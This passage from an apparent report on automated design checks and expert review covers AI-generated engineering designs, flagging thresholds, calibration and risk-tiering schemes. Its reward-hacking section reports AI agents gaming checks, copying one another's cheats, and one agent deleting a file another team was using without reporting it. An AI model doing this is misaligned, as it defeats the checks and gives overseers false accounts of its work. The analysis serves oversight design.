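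### Ending the loop without a person

In the wing-spar study a person settled whatever the checks could not. Yu and colleagues, whose system designed the floating wind-turbine foundation, let a program decide when a design was ready for certification. Their system, called The AI Engineer, first applies hard limits to each candidate. Simulations have to show that the platform doesn't tilt too far, that no part exceeds its strength, that fatigue stays within bounds and that the structure won't resonate with the turbine. A scoring program called the Automated Reviewer then marks the candidate from 0 to 100 on five qualities and combines the marks:

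score = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life

The search ends when a candidate scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each quality, the simulations show no violations, and the sizing of the parts is finished. Steel and cost make up 55% of the score. A design with the lowest permitted mark of 60 for fatigue and full marks on everything else would still score 94.

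Yu and colleagues tested the system on that one design problem. The winning design used less steel than the human design and cost 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, compared with 19,800. It scored 91, and the China Classification Society approved it in principle. They conclude that the threshold of 85 accurately predicts how professional regulators would judge a design.

One approval can't support that. They sent only their best candidate, so nobody knows whether the society would have refused a design that scored 65. The panel's three rounds of questions also led to revisions, so the design it approved was not quite the one that had passed the gate. And the threshold is the 90th percentile of reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so the gate would reject roughly nine in ten designs that real reviewers had accepted. This suggests that the score measures how economical a design is more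 than whether anyone would certify it.

Their other evidence compares the program's scores for 11 real floating wind projects with scores they derived from classification-society rules. The two sets had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. For 89% of projects, both scores were at least 60 and within 15 points of each other. That percentage must come from some other count, because no whole number of projects out of 11 gives 89%. The agreement is encouraging, but the same team produced both sets of scores, and neither came from a certifier.

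The main argument for letting a program end the search is that a mistake would do little harm. If the program stops too early, the society's panel receives a weak design and sends it back before anyone builds it. Scoring takes two to five minutes, so the system can compare far more candidates than a team of engineers could, and engineers can use its logs to trace each number to its calculation. The panel still reads the chosen design, and the engineer who submits it remains accountable for it. Human teams also settle most of their choices before they go to a certifier.

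However, the program decides what the panel will see. It searches thousands of candidates for the ones that do best on the measured qualities, and whatever the score leaves out can get worse without anyone noticing. When a solver fails to reach a stable answer, The AI Engineer can also relax the solver's tolerance and accept a less exact solution. The tolerance in Tan's wing-spar study was a different one, used to compare two meshes, but Tan treated an unsettled number as a reason to call in a person rather than a fault for the program to fix.

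Letting a program choose which design to submit seems reasonable on this evidence. Yu and colleagues go further and claim that the system can now explore thousands of new candidates with confidence that its gate matches certification standards. To support that claim, they would need to send the society many more designs, including some they expect it to refuse.

### Designs that satisfy a check and defeat its purpose

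Suppose a gate checks clear width and rejects a stair because the handrail makes it too narrow. An AI system then has to repair the design. Moving a wall would change the rooms on both sides, so the easiest repair is to delete the handrail. The stair then passes unless another check requires one.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a pass by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case Faisal describes, an agent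 that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

These tasks aren't building design, so the percentages don't apply to it. The differences between models still matter to anyone who runs a gate, because an office that switches to a cheaper model may get many more designs that pass for the wrong reason, even though a sound check gives the same formal guarantee whichever model produces the designs. The true rates may also be higher than the measured ones, since the programs that look for cheating can miss some of it, as the UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that models passed a set of cybersecurity tasks 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating.

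The instructions that accompany a gate can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. When they also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that statement.

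Agents that could see one another's work copied the cheats. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Rejecting the cheats helped but did not stop the copying. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one of these cheats in the shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected". Perhaps the rejected code still showed them a method that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently from the other models and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

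Every problem in these experiments had a broken test, so the experiments don't show how often agents cheat when the checks are sound. But real checks do break, as Solibri's unexplained flags on the health centre's doors showed. An AI needs a permitted way to report a broken check. In Vaid's teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one honest warning and two after a second warning. An office could also keep rejected designs away from the agents that make the next attempts.

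Hiding the check from the AI, as Tan did, makes the check harder to exploit but also makes a failed design harder to fix, because an AI told only "fail" has to guess what was wrong. A fair compromise is to report which requirement the design failed and by how much, but withhold the program that measured it. That wouldn't protect the handrail, which needs its own check or an architect who looks at the whole stair.

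### Proof as the strictest gate

An automatic gate for software can require a formal proof, which is stricter than measurement or testing. The proof shows that the program works for every input within stated limits, while a test shows this only for the inputs it tries. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

The difficulty has been that proofs took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to OpenNET's Russian-language report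 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software turned the existing tests into formal rules, and Claude then proved that the tested code would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The proofs are about the compiled code, which is what the processor runs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this a real improvement, because a proof about the source code is worth little if the compiler has a bug. The checked proofs need no human review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do. Two well-known systems with formal proofs, the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, had bugs even after years of scrutiny. Keles would like people to name the property that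 was proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

A software library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They are right, though their employer sells help with this work. The model is an even bigger concern for physical designs. A proof that the solver handled the wing spar's equations correctly would not show whether a real aircraft has anything like the perfectly rigid connection modeled at the tip.

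The specification gap can close completely when the requirement is itself formal, as with the layout rules that chip factories issue. For other requirements, someone has to read the rule and compare it with what people need. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a public registry of AI-written proofs in which software checks each proof and human experts can sign off the statement it establishes. An expert reviewing a rule for stairs in the same way would first check whether its definition of clear width mentions the handrail.

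## How measured uncertainty decides which cases are flagged

Automatic checks cover only some of the requirements, so the office has to choose which of the designs that pass should also go to an expert. It can estimate the probability that each design contains a fault and flag those above a threshold. The right threshold depends on the cost of a missed fault and the cost of a review.

### The cost threshold

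Call the probability of a fault *p*, the cost of a missed fault *L* and the cost of a review *c*. The reviewer catches a share *s* of the faults. If the office releases the design unread, the expected cost is *pL*. If a reviewer reads it, the office pays *c* and still bears *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, the expected cost of faults that the reviewer overlooks. Review is the cheaper choice when

*c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* < *pL*

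which simplifies to

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

If a review costs $200, a missed fault costs $50,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of faults, the office should flag every design whose fault probability exceeds 200 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 0.5%.

This is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort things into categories and may decline to answer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that declining has to cost more than a right answer and less than a wrong one. In the simplest form, set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*, so the program should decline when its chance of being wrong is above *c*. Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, so it has no *s*. Adding *s* raises the threshold, because a reviewer who overlooks faults is worth paying less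 often. If the reviewer caught only 40% of faults, the office should flag designs with more than a 1% chance of being faulty.

The rule depends only on whether a design's chance of a fault is above or below the threshold, so a design with a 3% chance and one with a 30% chance both go to the expert. But the difference between 0.4% and 0.6% determines whether anyone reads the design, and probabilities that small are very hard to estimate. According to the survey, Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimates, as they always are in practice.

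### Released faults and reviewers' hours

The error rate among released cases is the fraction of them that are faulty. A stricter threshold lowers both this rate and the automation rate. Suppose an office receives 10,000 plans and knows their fault probabilities: 0.1% for 6,000 of them, 0.4% for 2,500, 2% for 1,000 and 20% for 500. About 136 plans are faulty. The table uses the same costs as before, and its count of missed faults includes those the reviewer overlooks.

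| Plans flagged | Automation rate | Error rate among released plans | Missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.36% | 136 | $6.8 million |
| Only those at 20% | 95% | 0.38% | 56 | $2.9 million |
| Those at 2% or more | 85% | 0.19% | 40 | $2.3 million |
| Those at 0.4% or more | 60% | 0.10% | 32 | $2.4 million |
| All | 0% | none released | 27 | $3.4 million |

The cheapest choice is to flag plans at 2% or more, which is consistent with the 0.5% threshold. Also flagging the 0.4% group would add $500,000 in review costs and catch eight more faults, saving $400,000. Of the 40 faults missed at the cheapest setting, 24 are in plans that the reviewer read, so better reviewing would help more than flagging more plans.

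Tan requires a statistical gate to meet both a maximum error rate among released cases and a minimum automation rate, because either rate can look good by itself. An office could automate 95% of its reviews and still release many faulty plans, or it could avoid releasing faulty plans by releasing almost none at all.

The error rate is also an average across the released plans. At the cheapest setting it is 0.19%, but 2,500 of those plans have twice that risk. An office whose average is below 0.5% may still have released some plans with a risk above 0.5%.

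### When reviewers' time runs short

The rule assumes that the office can buy unlimited reviews at $200 each. Suppose its one reviewer has time for only 500 plans. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best policy gives a reviewer with limited time the cases where review brings the largest expected gain. In effect, the policy adds a charge for the reviewer's time, called a shadow price, that is just high enough to keep the work within the available hours.

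Here the reviewer would read the 500 plans with a 20% chance of a fault. The next plan has a 2% chance, so reviewing it would save an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $800, for a $200 fee. The office therefore loses an average of $600 on each such plan it leaves unread, which is a good reason to hire another reviewer.

Flagged cases also delay one another. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add this delay to the cost of a review, so the threshold for flagging rises as the backlog grows. If delay adds $400 to the $200 fee, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. They tested the idea on medical exam questions answered by a small language model. Accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert could clear each flagged question before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when questions piled up.

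In their model, once the queue is full, the system has to release the AI's answer. That may suit a help desk, but a permit office should make applicants wait, because an unsafe stair is just as dangerous when the office is busy.

A busy reviewer may also catch fewer faults. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy change with the amount of work already done. In the cost rule, *s* then falls during a long day, so a plan worth flagging to a reviewer in the morning may not be worth flagging to the same person at six in the evening.

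### Matching the case to the expert

So far *s* has been the same for every plan, but in reality a structural engineer might catch 95% of undersized beams and only 40% of blocked escape routes. Learning-to-defer methods estimate, for each case, how likely the AI and a particular expert are to be right. The system then gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right, or whichever has the lower expected cost.

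If a plan has a 0.8% chance of a blocked escape route, sending it to a structural engineer who catches 40% of such faults saves an expected 0.008 × 0.4 × $50,000, or $160, which is less than the fee. A fire engineer who catches 90% would save $360, so the plan should go there. If only the structural engineer is available, releasing the plan unread is cheaper on average. But an office that did this would release the faults its own staff are worst at finding, so it should hire a fire engineer or ask for a simpler escape route.

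*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with limits on each expert's workload. Its method needs only one expert's verdict per training case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed a verdict from every expert, which few organisations have. In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. Real analysts may make errors that are harder to predict.

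The results from medicine are more impressive. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to use the ordinary clinical process. In UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two readers and an arbitrator, while missing the same share of cancers and reducing clinicians' work by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

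Learning who is good at what also takes time, and the system makes mistakes while it learns. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, two image classifiers trained at different hospitals shared 2,000 medical images from a third. With the work split evenly, the error rate was about 23% for policies that learned as they went, compared with 16% for a benchmark that was built using all the answers and had no workload limits. A screening programme handles thousands of similar scans and eventually finds out which patients had cancer, but a design office handles far fewer cases, and a fault in a building may take years to show.

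### How many past cases it takes

Probability estimates are calibrated if they match how often faults occur, so that about 2% of the designs given a 2% chance of being faulty turn out to be faulty. An office can test its flagging rule on past designs by having experts find out which were faulty and counting how many of those the rule would have released.

A short record without faults is only weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate among released cases were *a*, the chance that *k* independent cases would all be free of faults would be (1 − *a*) to the power *k*. Once this chance falls to 5%, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *a*. This takes about 3/*a* cases without a fault. Tan gives the figures for 1% and 0.1%, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

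| Error rate to rule out | Fault-free released cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.005% | about 60,000 |

These are minimums. The sample includes only cases that the rule would release, so an office with an automation rate of 50% has to examine twice as many designs. A single fault in the sample raises the requirement from about 3/*a* to about 4.7/*a*. The office must also choose the threshold before it looks at these cases, because if it tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one with no faults, the absence of faults is partly due to luck.

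If a missed fault costs $5 million, perhaps because a balcony could collapse, the threshold falls to 200 / (0.8 × 5,000,000), or 0.005%. To show an error rate that low, the office needs about 60,000 fault-free cases. At 2,000 designs a year, that would take 30 years, and at $200 each the reviews would cost $12 million. If the experts who examine the sample overlook one fault in five, the office needs about 75,000 cases.

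An office can therefore almost never show from its own records that it is safe to skip the review for rare and costly faults. But because these faults are so expensive, the review is well worth its cost. Even if only one balcony in 10,000 is faulty, each $200 review saves $400 on average. The office should review every balcony unless a sound automatic check covers the fault, and it can decide this from the consequences alone, without a very precise estimate of *p*.

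A one-off design has no similar cases to count, and Tan does not allow a personal estimate of the probability to replace that count. Such a design therefore needs either a sound automatic check or review by a person.

An office may still be able to calibrate uncertainty estimates for a part that recurs, such as a bolted joint or a stair, provided the cases are independent. A tower with the same stair on forty floors counts as one case, or very few, because a mistake in the drawing appears on all forty.

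### What a model's stated confidence is worth

The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask the AI system that made the design how sure it is, but as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, the answer is more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it.

A model's internal signals may indicate whether its answer is right better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracks whether the answer is right and is nearly unrelated to the stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal made it much better calibrated. A developer who can inspect the model's internal workings can use this method, but an office that rents the model over the internet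 usually doesn't have that access.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They measured the average squared difference between that probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

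Flagging depends most on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The table shows four of the systems, with scores from the 375 cases the researchers used to choose thresholds. The ranking score is the chance that a correct verdict came with higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

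| System | Correct on all 375 cases | Ranking score | Correct on its most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 79.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 74.5% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate. But for the AI and reviewer together to get 76% of cases right, a person had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Both figures assume that the reviewer gets 90% of the flagged cases right. An office that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with a third more cases to review.

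Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and no threshold on them met the requirement, so every case had to go to a person. Yet a preview version of the same model was one of the two best in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test of calibration on short questions, so good calibration there evidently doesn't carry over to long professional tasks.

Chatrath and colleagues then tested each threshold, unchanged, on the other 375 cases. With GLM-5.2, a person would have had to review only 10.9% of the test cases, and 76.2% came out correct. But they rightly refused to approve the GLM-5.2 threshold, because with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

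Every system was wrong at least about 16% of the time, even on the half of the audits where it was most confident. That is more than thirty times the 0.5% threshold for the $50,000 fault. The comparison is a little unfair, because these audits were difficult and designs that have passed a gate should contain fewer faults. Still, stated confidence looks useful for deciding which designs to read first, but much too unreliable to justify leaving the rest unread.

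### When answers agree

An office can ask a model the same question many times and check how often the answers agree, rather than asking the model how sure it is. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers to each question in a run. Agreement correlated with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but only weakly. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

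GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones will make fewer such errors, but the cause remains. A model that misunderstands "clear width" and measures from wall to wall will probably do so all fifty times.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to ask several of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges classified the same set of items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, which is 15% of those 341 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item.

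Larger groups have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models fail together was only 2.3%, so the usual pairwise statistics can make a group of models look safer than it is. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, all the models failed on the same 7.9%.

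Different models also often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

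Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. None of these tests used engineering designs, so the exact rates won't transfer. But models trained on similar text are also likely to misunderstand a building code in similar ways.

If two models read different clear widths from the same drawing, at least one is wrong, and an expert should look. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the plan is safe to release, because both models can make the same error. Tan allows agreement to count towards a gate's score if the office calibrates that score against cases with known answers. Calibration reveals these shared errors, which would otherwise go into released designs, and the office then has to set a stricter threshold and release fewer designs.

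### When a calibration expires

A calibration connects scores to fault rates for one version of an AI system working on one kind of design. Tan requires a new calibration if either changes materially. Chatrath and colleagues rerun and retest the system if the AI, its tools or the kind of case changes. If only the cost of a review or the reliability target changes, they can recalculate from existing records.

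The threshold needs to be checked again for each new version of the AI, even one that is better than the last. Suppose the old version produced 136 faulty plans in 10,000, and the rule released 8,500 plans, 16 of them faulty. A new version produces half as many faulty plans, 68, but states high confidence almost everywhere, so the same threshold releases 9,900 plans, 50 of them faulty. The error rate among released plans has risen from 0.19% to 0.51%. Newer models are sometimes worse at judging their own reliability. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, by far the worst result, while Google's previous-generation models did better.

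A new kind of design can cause the same problem even if the AI has not changed. If an office calibrated its rule on houses on flat sites, its first hillside houses may have faults that did not appear in the sample, such as a half-flight of stairs with too little headroom, and the model's confidence may be just as high as before.

The office may not notice, because it never learns whether the plans it released were sound. Saketos and colleagues point out that a rule that starts by overestimating the AI's accuracy can get stuck this way, since it releases the cases that would have exposed the error. Their method starts with a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy and flags more cases until the experts' verdicts justify flagging fewer. The office could also have experts read a random sample of the plans that the rule would release, for as long as it uses the rule.

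To recalibrate, an office that receives 2,000 plans a year and can release 85% of them needs about two months to collect 299 releasable plans, and an expert has to read every one. To rule out an error rate of 0.1%, it needs 21 months. AI companies release new models much more often than that, so the office would have to keep using an old model to finish the count, even if a newer one produces better plans.

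## How consequence and novelty decide which designs get expert review

An office can also flag designs for expert review based on how much harm a fault could do and how unfamiliar the design is. This method needs no confidence score from the AI and no long record of past cases, so the office can keep using it when it changes models. Engineers used such schemes before AI, and regulators of aircraft and road bridges have published theirs in enough detail to show where they would have failed.

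### How Europe's aviation regulator chooses what to examine

An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets every applicable safety requirement, which produces far more evidence than the regulator can review. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides what to examine using a method called "level of involvement", with rules and guidance in its *21.B.70 Certification specifications*. The applicant sorts its evidence into groups that can be assessed separately, such as the tests and calculations for the cabin doors, and proposes how closely the agency should examine each group. The agency then decides its own level of involvement.

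It starts with the likelihood that a group contains a non-compliance nobody has noticed. This depends on novelty, complexity and the firm's record.

An item is novel if the technology, the requirement or the way of showing compliance is new to the industry, the applicant or the agency's own specialists. A material that one manufacturer has used for years is still novel for a manufacturer using it for the first time. Replacing a physical test with a simulation or changing software tools can also make an item novel. A firm that starts using AI for its analyses would therefore probably have to rate some familiar work as novel.

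An item is complex if, for example, the requirement is subjective, several specialisms must work together, or the result depends heavily on assumptions and might leave only a small safety margin. The firm's record comes from audits and earlier projects. A firm with no record gets the same rating as one with a poor record.

| Firm's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
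|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low or unknown | Medium | High | High |

Next, the agency asks whether a non-compliance would be critical, for example because the affected part could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure, or because the item noticeably changes the pilots' displays, controls or alerts. The agency then combines likelihood and criticality to determine the risk class.

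| Likelihood of an unnoticed non-compliance | Risk class if it would not be critical | Risk class if it would be critical |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 |
| High | 3 | 4 |

In class 1 the agency examines none of the evidence. In class 2 it typically reads a small part and attends few tests or none. In class 3 it reads a large amount and attends some tests. In class 4 it also goes through the test results in detail and attends many of the tests.

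Suppose a firm with a medium record proposes a new function that adjusts an airliner's trim automatically. Trim is the setting that holds the nose steady without the pilot pushing or pulling. A memorandum by EASA (2024), which adds guidance for each group of specialists, lists new flight-control functions as an example of novelty and automatic trim as an example of complexity. Because the item is novel and complex and the firm has a medium record, the likelihood is high. The function also changes how the aircraft handles, so the item is critical and falls into class 4. The agency's flight-control specialists would witness most of the certification tests. If the firm had a high record, the likelihood would be medium and the item would fall into class 3, where the specialists would witness only a few tests.

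Early in a project, nobody may know whether an item is critical. The agency's flight panel, which covers handling, performance and the cockpit, treats an item as critical if the applicant still has to do tests or analysis to find out whether it affects the aircraft's handling or performance. This is the right default for a design office too, because otherwise the least understood designs could get the least review.

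EASA wanted a simple process, so its *Proposed CM-21.A/21.B-001 Issue 01* gives novelty and complexity no weighting factors. A slightly unfamiliar bracket and an entirely new kind of wing therefore both count as "novel". The agency can move an item up or down a class if it records its reasons.

A more serious weakness is that consequences have little effect on the class. At any given likelihood, criticality raises the class by at most one, and at very low likelihood it makes no difference. A critical item that is neither novel nor complex, from a firm with a high record, falls into class 1. Under the cost threshold from the previous section, a large enough loss would justify reviewing such an item even if a fault were very unlikely.

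The firm's own engineers still check class 1 items for compliance. The agency can also open any file regardless of its class, and it samples project files when it audits a firm. An office that copies the matrix should also copy the sampling.

### Who checks a road bridge

Under the UK standard for highway structures, each design's category determines how independent its checker must be. Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates* traces the system to the 1970s, after bridge failures in several parts of the world. The table follows a version of National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) that has since been replaced.

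| Category | Typical structures | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 metres, no departures from standards | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single span of 5 to 20 metres, no departures from standards | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Whatever fits no other category | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
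| 3 | Complex structures, such as those with a span over 50 metres, a novel design, moving parts or critical parts that are hard to inspect | A team from another organisation, which the approving authority has to accept |

A second engineer checks every design, even a culvert, whereas under the aviation method the regulator may examine nothing. The category criteria also exclude the designer's record, so a famous firm's 60-metre span gets the same level of check as any other firm's.

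Many of the criteria are measurements, such as span and retaining wall height, which a program could read from a building model. Span is an imperfect measure of consequence, though, because a 4-metre bridge can carry a busy road, so the authority can raise or lower the category. If someone later proposes a departure from the standards on a category 0 or 1 structure, the authority has to review the category, and the structure will typically move to category 2.

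The checker has to build a separate analytical model and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, although the two can compare results. Even if both follow these rules, using the same language model to set up their analyses could make the check less independent, because both may repeat its mistakes. An office that requires an independent check should therefore ask which AI models each side used.

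### Three tiers for AI-written code

In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) applies the same idea to code that AI agents write for banks and other regulated firms. A program assigns each task to one of three tiers before the agent starts work.

| Tier | When a person decides | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the AI writes the code, and again before release | The code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight | Lowering the threshold for approving a loan |
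| 2 | Before release | The code affects customers directly, or affects them indirectly and either involves personal data or can't be undone | Adding a date filter to a banking app |
| 3 | Only if monitoring finds a problem | None of the above | Making an internal tool retry a failed step |

Changing the loan threshold may mean editing only one number, but it gets the most review because of what that number controls. Under a scheme based on the size of the change, it would have skipped that review. In tier 1, the person also approves the approach before any code exists, when rejecting it wastes little work.

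The program applies its tests in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles the tier. Two safeguards near the end send a task to tier 1 if the program has low-confidence information about it or if the code feeds directly into a regulated function. A more distant connection to a regulated function puts the task in tier 2.

The procedure applies these two safeguards too late. A change to a staff-only tool that feeds directly into loan approval goes to tier 1. If the bank opens the same tool to customers, the change drops to tier 2, because the test for customer-facing code comes earlier and ends the procedure. This is a counterexample to Kang's claimed proof that raising a risk never lowers the tier. A customer-facing task with uncertain information also stops at tier 2, even though the procedure is meant to escalate when in doubt. Moving the two safeguards to the start would fix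 both problems. Even then, a staff-only program that permanently deletes personal data could end up in tier 3, with no human approval.

Kang tested the scheme only on paper. By Kang's own reading, it addressed all 17 applicable requirements in a Bank of Thailand policy on AI. Kang also compared it with four other frameworks on six features. Kang chose the features, so it is not very surprising that only this scheme had all six.

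Kang also estimated that AI coding under the scheme would keep about 91% of its unreviewed speed. Kang assumed that 70% of tasks would be in tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% in tier 2 at 85%, and 10% in tier 1 at 55%. These inputs are estimates, and nobody has measured how many faults the scheme would miss.

A type of task can move to a lower tier after at least 20 releases in a row without a problem, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% and a compliance officer agrees. By the formula in the previous section, 20 clean releases are compatible with a true fault rate of almost 14%. That evidence may be enough for an internal logging tool, but it is far too weak for anything used to decide whether people get a loan.

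### The Hyatt Regency walkways

All these schemes depend on somebody classifying the work correctly. A change is especially easy to misclassify because the design around it is already approved. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The US National Bureau of Standards investigated the collapse and reported in 1982.

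One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway to the lower one, and a nut under each beam held the beam up. During construction, a change replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the upper walkway hung from the roof and the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one.

Call the load from each walkway on one rod *P*.

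| | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Load at the top of the rod from the roof | 2*P* | 2*P* |
| Load on the nut under the upper beam | *P* | 2*P* |

The original design was like two people holding the same rope. The version that was built was like one person holding the rope while the other hung from that person's ankles. The rope carries the same weight either way, so an engineer who checked only the strength of the rods would have found no difference.

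The investigators found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load halved that to roughly 30%, so the walkways as built could support little more than their own weight.

In 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the disciplinary action against the engineers responsible. According to its decision, a technician checking the steel fabricator's drawings had asked the project engineer about the switch from one rod to two, and the engineer had answered that it was basically the same.

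This change would not have been flagged as novel, because steel rods, nuts and beams are ordinary parts, or as complex, because anyone who draws the forces can see the problem in a minute. It would have been flagged for its consequences, since the connection held up two floors with people on and under them. But under the European aviation matrix, a critical item that is neither novel nor complex is class 1 if the firm has a strong record, so the regulator would not have reviewed it.

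The highway standard would have worked better for the original design. It puts bridges with suspension systems in category 3, which requires another organisation to analyse the design independently. The standard doesn't apply to hotels, but a similar rule would have required the same analysis for the walkways. A competent checker who calculated the strength of the connection would have found it too weak before anyone proposed the second rod.

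The standard might still have missed the change itself, because it relies on the same judgement that failed in Kansas City. The inspector on site must report any amendment with structural implications, and the designer must then submit an addendum and revised certificates. But an engineer who thinks two rods are basically the same as one would see no structural implications to report.

### The 737 MAX

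Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft the next year, having delegated much of the review to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

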